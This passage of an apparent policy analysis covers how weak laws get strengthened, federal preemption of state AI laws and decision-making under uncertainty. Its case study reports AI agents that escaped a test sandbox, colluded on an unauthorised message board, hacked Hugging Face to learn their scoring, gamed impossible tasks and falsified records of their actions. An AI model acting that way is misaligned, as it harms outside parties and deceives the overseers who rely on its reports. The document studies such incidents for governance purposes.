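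The early laws helped partly because federal scientists had used them to gather evidence on the health effects of common pollutants, which the new standards could draw on. The laws had also visibly failed. In May 1970 a group working with the campaigner Ralph Nader blamed Senator Edmund Muskie for the weakness of the 1967 law. Muskie, who was preparing to run for president, produced a much tougher bill that summer.

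But about 20 million Americans had taken part in the first Earth Day that April, and public concern might have produced a strong law even without the earlier weak ones. Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian argued in 1985 that car companies came to accept national limits because states were starting to write different and increasingly strict ones.

By contrast, Congress left the core of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 unchanged for 40 years. The act allowed about 62,000 existing chemicals to stay on the market without review. Before the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could order tests on one of them, it generally needed evidence of possible danger, which the tests themselves would often have supplied. To restrict a chemical, the agency had to show an unreasonable risk and choose the least burdensome remedy. It spent ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos,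 and a court threw most of the ban out in 1991. The agency didn't propose banning another existing chemical under the same power for about 25 years.

People in a smoggy city could see that the air laws weren't working, but the chemicals act produced so little information that voters had no such obvious sign of its failure. Reform came in 2016, and outside pressure was again a major cause. Several states had restricted chemicals, the EU had adopted a much stricter law, and manufacturers wanted uniform national rules that customers would trust. Congress removed the least-burdensome test and ordered the EPA to review existing chemicals. In return, it limited states' power to regulate chemicals.

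Timing explains some of the difference between the two histories. The air laws became stronger while the environmental movement was growing, whereas the chemicals act passed only a few years before the Reagan administration set out to reduce regulation. American drug law also started out weak, but its biggest changes came after the disasters of 1937 and 1962.

### When a national law overrides the states

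In both histories, state laws gave companies a reason to accept stronger federal ones. A weak federal AI law could remove that pressure by overriding state laws, which is called preemption.

From 1966, US cigarette packs had to carry a one-line warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, tobacco companies had lobbied for this warning in place of stronger ones, and had fought a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on every pack. The weak federal rule then blocked stronger state efforts. Congress later toughened the warnings and banned broadcast advertising, but it did not let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco until 2009.

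Technology companies argue that different rules in every state are expensive to follow. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and estimated that federal preemption of state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate relies on the association's own assumptions. The complaint about different rules is reasonable, but a national law could address it whether its standards were strict or weak.

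Congress has so far refused to override state AI laws without replacing them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on them. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its AI law with a milder one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the company xAI and the Justice Department. A threat to override a state law may therefore be enough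 to weaken it.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's office said in *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the draft would turn the leading state rules on transparency and audits into national standards.

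Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety anyone had introduced, but thought it would do more harm than good as written. The draft would have overridden any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Courts would probably apply this to laws that companies can obey only by changing how they train a model, possibly including some rules that protect children from chatbots. Bullock was more concerned about the laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, when AI will be more capable and its dangers harder to deny. States have passed AI laws far more easily than Congress has, so a decent framework from 2026 could stay in place long after it had become inadequate.

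The same draft is also good evidence that weak AI laws can lead to stronger ones. It copied some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from California's SB 53, then added outside audits, $100 million a year for the federal testing centre CAISI, and a power to set minimum standards for the documents that companies publish. SB 53 has no such power, and Bullock says xAI complies with the law by publishing a bare-bones framework. But Trahan's stated reason for supporting the draft was Anthropic's announcement in April of Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. SB 53 therefore seems to have influenced the draft's wording more than the willingness to legislate.

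The FRONTIER Act, which the same two members introduced in July, has a narrower override. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, states could impose no new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. They could still protect minors and regulate how people use AI. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would turn this ceiling into a floor, so that more protective state laws would survive. The full text had not appeared by the end of the month. "More protective" will need a definition, because a state might, for example, demand faster incident reports that contain less detail.

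The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, presents the Clean Air Act as a model for a federal floor, a minimum standard that states can exceed. That is accurate for factories and power stations, but not for new cars. In 1967 Congress barred every state except California from setting its own limits for them, and in 1977 it let other states copy California's. This one exception kept a stricter standard in place for decades, but exceptions are vulnerable, and in 2025 Congress voted to cancel several of the federal waivers that California needs for its vehicle rules.

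### What seems to help a law grow

These few cases suggest some features that help, although it is easy to find patterns once we know how each case ended. Leaving states free to go further looks the most important. If supporters of a federal AI law cannot get that, they could ask for its override of state laws to expire while its safety duties continue. Companies would then have a reason to bargain over a stronger national law as the expiry date approached, much as chemical manufacturers did before 2016.

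Officials also need the power to demand information before they can prove that something is dangerous. The chemicals act failed badly on this, and an AI law would repeat the mistake if it let officials order tests only after an accident.

An agency should have the power to tighten rules as well as relax them. The summary of the July FRONTIER Act says a new Under Secretary could raise the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending that determine which developers the law covers. It doesn't mention a power to lower them, which officials might need as training gets cheaper.

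A weak law is also more likely to be strengthened if people outside the agency can see when it isn't working. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general receive incident reports and sue companies for violations. State officials would know enough to argue for better federal rules, even if the act blocked new state ones.

Congress may strengthen even a well-designed law too slowly. It took seven years to get from the first Clean Air Act to a strong version, and 40 years to fix the chemicals law. If dangerous AI is three years away and nothing alarming happens first, a weak law is probably worth only what it does in those three years. An advocate who expects slower AI progress, or a clear warning that speeds up legislators, has more reason to count the benefits of a stronger law that might follow.

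## The 2026 Hugging Face break-in as a test case

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told them to attack another company. American politicians have since argued about what to do, so the break-in is an early example of how a government responds when an AI system escapes its developer's control and harms an outsider.

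### What happened

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The test environment was supposed to keep them off the open internet. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without help. It announced the breach on 16 July, before anyone had publicly connected it with OpenAI. On 21 July OpenAI said its models were responsible.

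OpenAI then invited in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and Greenblatt, whose estimates for Plans A to E appeared earlier, spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

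Many of the agents on the board had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI first thought they had attacked Hugging Face to find the test answers, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test would score them. They also worked on disguising the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the records it evaluated.

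The investigators had far more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on AI tools that often made mistakes. OpenAI also set the period they could examine. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's handling of earlier incidents or its plans to prevent another one.

### From July to December

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House, which would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident. They could be fined up to $2 million a day for an ordinary violation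 and ten times as much for ignoring an emergency order. Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, noted the catch that the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch.

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day.

On 21 August, OpenAI also urged California to extend SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier, to require companies to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes an AI executive who said the cost of complying could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but that the rules might be needed anyway.

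Congress became much more active on AI in the second week of September. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Two days later Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced an investigation of OpenAI, and Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked the company to let federal cybersecurity agencies assess its models. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders was also planning a bill to ban superintelligent AI.

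Meanwhile, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill. LaCasse reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that people close to the talks thought only this bill had a realistic chance of passing before the November elections. No such bill passed. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September.

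The White House chose voluntary commitments. On 29 September it announced an executive order and an accord with AI companies. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). On 30 September Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents. Hawley said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear.

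On 16 October Politico published the draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim feared this bill would forestall stronger rules. In November the Democrats won control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), AI did not seem to decide many votes, but strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Any such law would still need President Trump's signature.

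California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Two days later House Democrats elected Lieu, the Kill Switch Act's sponsor, to their fourth-highest post, which gives him a say in the next House's agenda. The MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act followed around the start of December.

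The table shows what all this had produced by 6 December.

| Measure | Status | Binding on AI companies? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July; Trahan is revising it | No |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate | No |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | No |
| White House accord | Six companies have signed | No, voluntary |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405, on verification organisations and auditors | Signed in September | Law, with main deadlines in January 2028 and January 2029 |

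The accord at least has an early deadline. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by the end of January. But Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

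### The case that the warning was clear

A warning shot is clear only if policymakers attribute it to AI, and the break-in easily meets that condition. OpenAI named its own models as the attackers within a week of Hugging Face's announcement, and no one seriously disputed the cause afterward. Investigators of a pandemic or an ordinary cyberattack would rarely get such an admission from those responsible.

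Many people also took it as a sign of worse to come. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told the September hearing "These are our warning shots", and added that we might be less lucky next time. Mission Local reported that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for slower development. OpenAI described the incident as a warning about increasingly capable AI. In his letter to Altman, Hawley asked about existential risk as well as the break-in, and about what would happen if agents hacked banks or utilities.

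Congress's proposals also became stronger. In early December, Hashim and colleagues wrote that vague statements by politicians had turned into bills that tackle the risks. All three main bills would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

### The case that it was weak

The people who would have to act disagreed about what the break-in meant. Two months after it, President Trump, who can veto any bill, called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was elusive and that Trump still opposed regulation.

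Sceptics can also explain the break-in as a badly secured test rather than evidence that AI systems will resist control, because OpenAI had removed the models' safeguards and asked them to hack. That explanation doesn't account for hundreds of agents working together on something they recognised as outside their tasks, or for their attempts to disguise it. But the public did not learn most of this until METR's report came out five weeks after OpenAI's admission. Until then, people believed that one or two agents had carried out the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). By MIRI's criteria, the event was well attributed but not very visceral, since it injured nobody and most people had never heard of the victim.

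Even some of the legislative activity may have had another cause. According to LaCasse, Coxon's resignation largely motivated the September talks between Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune. The researcher's warning apparently influenced these senators more than the break-in did, though the break-in may have made them more willing to believe it.

At the hearing, senators disagreed about how China would act. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reported that Joni Ernst, a Republican, thought China would not pause if the United States did, and that the Democrat Gary Peters had a similar worry. Ruben Gallego, also a Democrat, doubted that a government which censors the internet so heavily would let rogue agents operate freely. This disagreement is poor evidence that the warning was weak. Ernst wanted stronger safeguards as well as continued development,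 and a senator can accept that the danger is real but still oppose a measure that might help a rival.

Opinion polls aren't enough to answer this question. A Transformer poll found that voters want the next president to support an AI slowdown, but the question was about AI in general. To measure what the break-in changed, we would need answers to the same question from before July. Voters also don't decide whether a bill reaches the floor.

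On balance, the break-in was a weak warning shot for federal legislation, at least until the elections. Its cause was clear, but the people whose agreement a law would need still disputed its meaning. Its meaning was clearer to the safety researchers who studied it, though the witnesses at a hearing on rogue AI are not a random sample of researchers. The break-in also had some effect inside OpenAI, which paused part of its work on a later model, Astra, until it had better security controls.

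The break-in's classification will change to a clear warning shot if most members of the new Congress come to see it as a sign of worse to come. Even then, a president who disagrees could veto a bill, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of the votes in each house. Estimates of a bill's chances after a clear warning should therefore account for a possible veto.

### What the law required and what OpenAI volunteered

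California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. The break-in caused no injury or catastrophic harm, and the law's only category that does not require harm, deception by a model, excludes tests designed to provoke deception. At a state hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold". The assembly member who chaired the hearing said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

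The most relevant duty may have been to send the state regular summaries of internal risk assessments, as described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. But a company can't summarise a danger it hasn't assessed, and a summary of risks doesn't replace a report that something has gone wrong.

Federal arrangements were aimed at a later stage. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that a June executive order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before releasing them. At least one of the models in the break-in was unreleased and already dangerous inside the company, so a review just before release would have come too late.

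The public learned what happened mainly because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. If OpenAI had kept quiet, people would have known only that some AI-driven attacker had broken into a technology company, and many would have blamed criminals or a foreign state. OpenAI's admission left the cause undisputed. Within weeks, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute announced serious containment failures of their own. After these disclosures, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI said that voluntary reports had proven insufficient and called for mandatory reporting backed by the power to investigate.

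METR's experience supports the call for investigative powers, because an agency with a legal right of access would not depend on companies to invite it in. OpenAI gave METR's investigators over a thousand unredacted records and invited them back twice when they wanted more, but it could also remove non-public information from their report. METR stands by its conclusions, but says it knew such a report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions.

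The biggest gap concerns what OpenAI knew beforehand. Mission Local reports that the company had detected irregular activity in May, about two months before the attack, and that the investigators agreed not to examine how well it had responded. Senator Hawley complained about the investigators' limited view and, according to *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026), demanded internal communications about the company's decisions by 1 October. A duty to report escapes from a test, even harmless ones, might have alerted officials in the spring. But they would still have needed staff who could see why the reports mattered, and that step was missing before the Three Mile Island accident.

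Officials did have general powers. California's attorney general opened an investigation and later sued, and Congress could hold hearings. A private group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, also sued OpenAI under the state's computer-access law, seeking an order to keep the company's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI called that suit completely without merit. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told senators that existing negligence and product-liability law might apply, but that criminal laws traditionally depend on human intent, which is hard to find when an agent acts by itself. These powers can punish a company or force it to hand over documents, usually after months of argument, but they are much less useful for stopping a system that is still running.

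### Were the bills ready?

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to a bill prepared before it was needed. Its sponsors had published a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June, and *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the July bill as drawn from it. When OpenAI made its admission, the draft already had a sponsor from each party and had received several weeks of public criticism that the sponsors could learn from.

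This preparation got the bill introduced quickly but did not make it law quickly. By December Trahan was revising it to let states go further, and Obernolte was still in talks but had not formally joined the new version. The old dispute over state laws, which had also held up oil-spill legislation for years, continued after the crisis.

The Kill Switch Act is harder to classify. Its central idea was at least two years old, since California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, would have required a shutdown capability. Lieu and Moran may have started drafting before July, since two days is very little time to write a bill from scratch, but they had not published one.

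The bill that members of Congress introduced in response to the break-in might not have covered it. It covers incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and systems that a company offers to other people. The break-in began inside a structured test and involved an unreleased model. This gap suggests that the bill was written in haste or, perhaps, with another kind of accident in mind. Some exemption is reasonable, because testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour and would otherwise have to report their successes constantly. The exemption could end when a system gets out of the test.

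SB 813 and AB 1405 were better prepared, since California legislators had been working on both since early 2025. Governor Newsom signed them only seven weeks after OpenAI's admission. But the legislative session was due to finish at the end of August, so the bills might have passed without the break-in. The system they set up for checking AI companies will take years to start, and neither contains a kill switch, so they would not help much if another swarm of agents escaped next month.

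### What one unfinished case can show

As of early December, only four and a half months have passed since OpenAI's admission, so the lack of a federal statute is weak evidence that none will come. Of the six American laws in the earlier table, only the Patriot Act and the 1962 drug law passed this soon after their crises. The median delay was about eight months, which here would mean March 2027. Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

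By a rough calculation, the delay so far should only slightly change anyone's view of whether Congress is responsive. Suppose a responsive Congress has a 60 per cent chance of eventually passing a law after an event like this, an unresponsive one has a 10 per cent chance, and we think the two equally likely. Suppose also that a third of such laws pass within four and a half months, as two of those six did. The absence of a law so far then lowers the probability that Congress is responsive from 50 to about 45 per cent. If two-thirds of such laws pass within a year, a full year without one would lower it to 39 per cent. A strong law in 2027 would raise it to 86 per cent if we were sure that the break-in had caused it.

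If a law passed in 2027, we probably could not be sure that the break-in caused it, because we cannot observe what would have happened if the 700 agents had stayed in their test. Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed some legislators in April, Coxon resigned in September, other companies disclosed their own escapes, and an election changed who controls Congress. In Kingdon's terms, the problem and politics streams were moving at the same time, and the law might owe more to the election than to the agents.

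The Hugging Face break-in is enough to show that a serious loss of control can fall outside a reporting law written for frontier AI, and that a bill introduced in response can have the same gap. Legislators can fix both problems without knowing how likely the next break-in is. But we can't use this case to estimate how many similar incidents stayed secret, because we know about it only through the involved companies' decisions to disclose it. It also doesn't show how governments would respond to an AI accident that killed people, or to one whose developer denied everything.

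## Choosing policies when the odds are disputed

The Hugging Face break-in did not settle how likely a clear warning is, or what Congress would do after a worse accident. These questions involve deep uncertainty, which means the people involved can't agree on how one event leads to another, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them. People who reject each other's probabilities can't settle their argument with an expected-value calculation, but they can check whether their disagreement affects the choice of policy, and look for policies that would do reasonably well whoever is right.

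### Break-even odds

In the earlier invented example, a reporting law removed 2, 6 and 1 points of catastrophe risk in the scenarios with a clear warning, a weak warning and no warning. A shelf-ready bill removed 7, 2 and 0, and binding rules removed 3, 3 and 5. With probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 for those scenarios, the reporting law had the highest expected value, at 3.8 points against 3.4 for binding rules.

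Suppose two advocates agree on the 0.3 probability of a clear warning but dispute how to divide the rest between "weak" and "none". Each percentage point moved from "weak" to "none" lowers the reporting law's score by 0.05 points and raises the score for binding rules by 0.02. Binding rules score higher than the law once the probability of no warning exceeds about 26 per cent. If one advocate puts that probability at 5 per cent and the other at 20, they should choose the same policy and don't need to settle the difference. If their estimates are 20 and 35 per cent, the difference affects which policy they should choose, so they know to focus on that probability.

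When the probability of a clear warning is also in dispute, the reporting law beats binding rules as long as

4 × probability of a clear warning + 7 × probability of no warning < 3

Across all possible combinations of the three probabilities, binding rules have the highest expected value in about 44 per cent, the shelf-ready bill in 30 per cent and the reporting law, which came first on the original odds, in only 26 per cent. But these figures weight every combination equally, including some that hardly anyone believes, such as a 95 per cent chance of a clear warning.

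### Choosing by regret

Regret can be calculated without probabilities. After a clear warning, the shelf-ready bill removes 7 points and the reporting law removes 2, so the reporting law's regret in that scenario is 5 points.

| Regret, in points | Clear warning shot | Weak warning shot | No warning | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting law | 5 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Shelf-ready bill | 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
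| Binding rules | 4 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

A common rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Here that policy is binding rules, even though the reporting law has a higher expected value. Someone who cares only about making the worst case as good as possible would also choose binding rules, since they always remove at least 3 points.

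Giving the three scenarios equal probabilities also favours binding rules, but this result depends on how we divide the scenarios. Suppose we split the weak-warning scenario into one where people dispute the accident's cause and one where they dispute its meaning, without changing any of the benefits. With equal probabilities, weak warnings now get half of the total, and the reporting law wins by 3.75 points to 3.5. One advantage of using regrets is that they stay the same however we divide the scenarios.

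The table assumes that each policy is certain to pass. An advocate deciding what to campaign for should first multiply each policy's benefits by its chance of enactment, which we earlier put at 50 per cent for the reporting law, 90 per cent for the shelf-ready bill and 20 per cent for binding rules. The largest regrets are then 5.3, 1.2 and 5.7 respectively, so the shelf-ready bill becomes the safest choice by a wide margin and binding rules become the riskiest. The regret argument for binding rules is therefore much stronger for a legislator who has the votes than for a campaigner.

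The choice also depends on which futures are included. Suppose we add a future in which AI is harmless to the original table. The reporting law and the shelf-ready bill do no damage there, but binding rules do as much damage as 6 points of catastrophe risk. Their largest regret rises to 6, so a legislator who minimises the largest regret would switch to one of the other two, which tie at 5. Binding rules would keep their lead if the damage were only one point, as we assumed earlier, and would lose it if the damage exceeded 5 points.

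### Robust decision making

Robust decision making (RDM) is a more thorough way to look for a policy's weaknesses. It grew out of an argument at RAND, an American research organisation, about computer simulations of war. In 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics at RAND challenged the simulations' supporters to predict how the war would go. The supporters declined, saying the models were for insight, not prediction, and the sceptics wondered what such insight was worth.

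In robust decision making (RDM), analysts run a model many times under different assumptions to find those under which a plan fails. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, says the aim is to improve decisions rather than predictions. This approach also changes the political debate, because when a policy rests on one forecast, its opponents can attack the forecast without discussing whether the policy is sensible.

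An RDM study starts with four lists: the uncertainties the participants can't control, the policies available, the models that connect actions to results, and the measures of success. In our example, there are three policies, the model is the expected-value formula, and the measure is points of risk removed. The uncertainties include how likely each kind of warning is and how much of a prepared bill Congress would pass.

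The analysts then run each policy through many combinations of assumptions. We can do this by hand for the shelf-ready bill, with a target of removing 3 points on average. We set the probability of a clear warning at 10, 30 or 50 per cent, and the probability of no warning at 10, 20 or 40 per cent. Since legislators may weaken the bill, we assume it removes 7, 5 or 3 points after a clear warning. The bill reaches the target in only seven of the 27 combinations.

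Next, the analysts look for what the failures have in common. In 15 of the 20 failures, either a clear warning is only 10 per cent likely or the bill removes only 3 points after such a warning. A real study may have thousands of runs, so an algorithm groups the failures into clusters. Each cluster becomes a scenario for people to discuss. The scenarios therefore come out of the analysis, whereas in ordinary scenario planning somebody chooses them at the start.

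Suppose the bill's sponsors move its reporting duties into a measure that takes effect immediately, and that this raises the benefit after a weak warning from 2 points to 4. The revised policy reaches the target in 18 of the 27 combinations. Seven of the nine remaining failures involve a 40 per cent chance of no warning, so the sponsors should next improve how the policy performs when there is no warning.

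Finally, the sponsors compare the trade-offs. The original bill needed only a draft and some sponsors, while the revised one needs Congress to pass something now. The sponsors have to judge whether eleven more successes justify a harder vote, because no calculation can determine this. They may decide to start again with a different policy or target.

David Robalino and Robert Lempert did an early study of this kind in 2000. Economists generally favour taxing carbon emissions, but many governments also subsidise clean technology, and people disagree about whether they should. Robalino and Lempert compared four policies: a carbon tax, subsidies, both together and neither.

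Their model had 30 uncertain inputs, such as the future cost of solar power and how readily businesses learn about new equipment from one another. An algorithm searched for the most varied set of inputs that could still reproduce economic growth and the market shares of energy technologies since 1950. It found 1,611 futures that all matched this history, but their mid-21st-century emissions differed by up to a factor of ten.

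Combining the tax with subsidies gave low regret across a wide range of these futures and the smallest maximum regret. The tax alone could do better if early users of a technology did little to make it cheaper or more familiar for everyone else. Opponents of subsidies could therefore see which assumption about technology their position depended on.

### Plans with signposts and triggers

RDM studies often recommend a policy that changes as people learn more. In an adaptive pathway, officials decide on the first steps, the signposts they will watch and the triggers for further steps. Groves, Molina-Perez and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describe how this kind of analysis helped seven American states plan for water shortages on the Colorado River. Analysts worked out the best package of measures for each of many futures. Measures that appeared in most packages came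 first, and the rest depended on how conditions developed.

An AI pathway might start with reporting duties and trained staff, because many later measures would rely on them. Outside testing could then become mandatory if an AI system escaped a test and broke into another company's computers. The Hugging Face break-in would have met that condition. In the no-warning scenario it would never be met, so the law would also need a trigger based on what AI can do, such as carrying out AI research without human help. A fixed date would be cruder but much harder for companies to dispute. Every trigger also has to come early enough to leave time to set up the measure it starts.

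AI companies already use triggers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise stricter safeguards once their models reach certain abilities (Mengesha 2026, *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*). These triggers are internal to each company and deal with each hazard separately. They don't cover, for example, a model that copies itself out of the company but fails to improve itself, leaving everyone unsure how dangerous it is. Triggers can also loosen rules. Anthropic's policy lets the company lower some safeguards if a competitor passes a threshold without them.

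Mengesha recommends using RDM instead of relying on contested forecasts, and proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would describe possible crises, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan saying what they would do and when. They might have to post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act. Even without bonds, the plans would be useful because officials could notice if two organisations were each counting on the other to act first.

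Experiments that Mengesha cites suggest another reason to agree on a trigger. Participants could pay into a common fund to prevent a disaster, but cooperation collapsed when they did not know the threshold for disaster. Nobody knows the threshold for AI either. Governments might still cooperate more readily if they agreed on a trigger, though it will give false comfort if they set it in the wrong place.

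### Acting before the evidence is complete

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that governments sometimes have to act on incomplete evidence. They draw on the study of complex systems, such as power grids and financial markets, in which a small failure can spread from one part to many others. The harm from delay often compounds in such systems, while the cost of acting early grows steadily. Suppose a safeguard costs one unit a month, and a problem that does one unit of damage today doubles every month. Waiting six months saves six units, but the damage grows from one unit to 64.

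Kolt and colleagues want officials to be able to tighten a standard when interim tests reveal a dangerous ability, without waiting for the final results. They also want rules that work on a large scale. If thousands of firms use the same faulty trading tool, human inspectors can't check every copy, so regulators may need imperfect automated checks.

The argument depends on the assumption that harm will spread. Kolt and colleagues treat the number of connections between AI and other systems as a central question, but leave the details to later work. Their assumption is plausible for AI agents that can operate power stations or bank accounts, but much less plausible for a model on one isolated computer. The harm from an early rule can also multiply if the rule holds back a technology that other inventions would have built on.

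Kolt and colleagues also disagree with Mengesha about how precise a trigger should be. They observe that the main AI frameworks allow for revision but don't specify what information would prompt it. They see advantages in this, since nobody can list every contingency in advance. But an official with complete discretion can always find a reason to wait, especially when a powerful company is asking for more time. A law could require action when a trigger is met and also allow officials to act sooner.

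### Rehearsing AI crises

RAND has also rehearsed AI crises with policymakers. In its Day After AGI exercises, a group usually plays the president's senior national security advisers for two hours. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition but often means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Girven, who works on the project, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds.

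One of these scenarios closely resembles the loss-of-control accidents discussed earlier. A cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents that no one controls and that are spreading around the world. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the game, beginning in spring 2025. The 50 participants were 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts.

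The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If China had launched it, they thought the United States should respond forcefully and prevent any move against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They thought it would be very hard to do both. A wrong guess could therefore do serious harm, which makes it much more valuable to have records and investigators in place before an accident.

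The players also named some "no-regret" measures, which they would take whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. This is a looser idea than the regret in the table, because isolating a data centre can be expensive and the players did not calculate whether another measure would have done more good.

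*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants about an AI-designed virus that escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. The participants' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers a third scenario, in which China announces a $200 billion project to build AGI within a year and an American company says it has already built AGI. According to Girven, common themes across six runs included the need to verify such technical claims and to analyse AI threats quickly.

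In all three scenarios, participants wanted better ways to find out what was happening. This is modest evidence that reporting duties and technical staff are useful in many futures. But participants in each exercise faced a confusing crisis and were then asked what they lacked, so we would expect them to want information.

We also can't learn much from the exercises about the no-warning scenario, because each one starts with a crisis the players can see. Smith and colleagues think American policy on AGI will probably develop through crises and incidents. They have suggested rerunning the scenario with players who can trace the attack quickly. Comparing those runs with the earlier ones would come much closer to measuring a policy's marginal benefit.

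### Preparing for the worst

In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, RAND researchers Chorev and Predd (2025) argue more broadly that leaders should prepare for AI crises whether or not they expect the technology to advance quickly. They point out that the September 11 attacks, the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each upset an American president's plans. Policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind these events, but they mostly failed to plan for the hardest versions of them.

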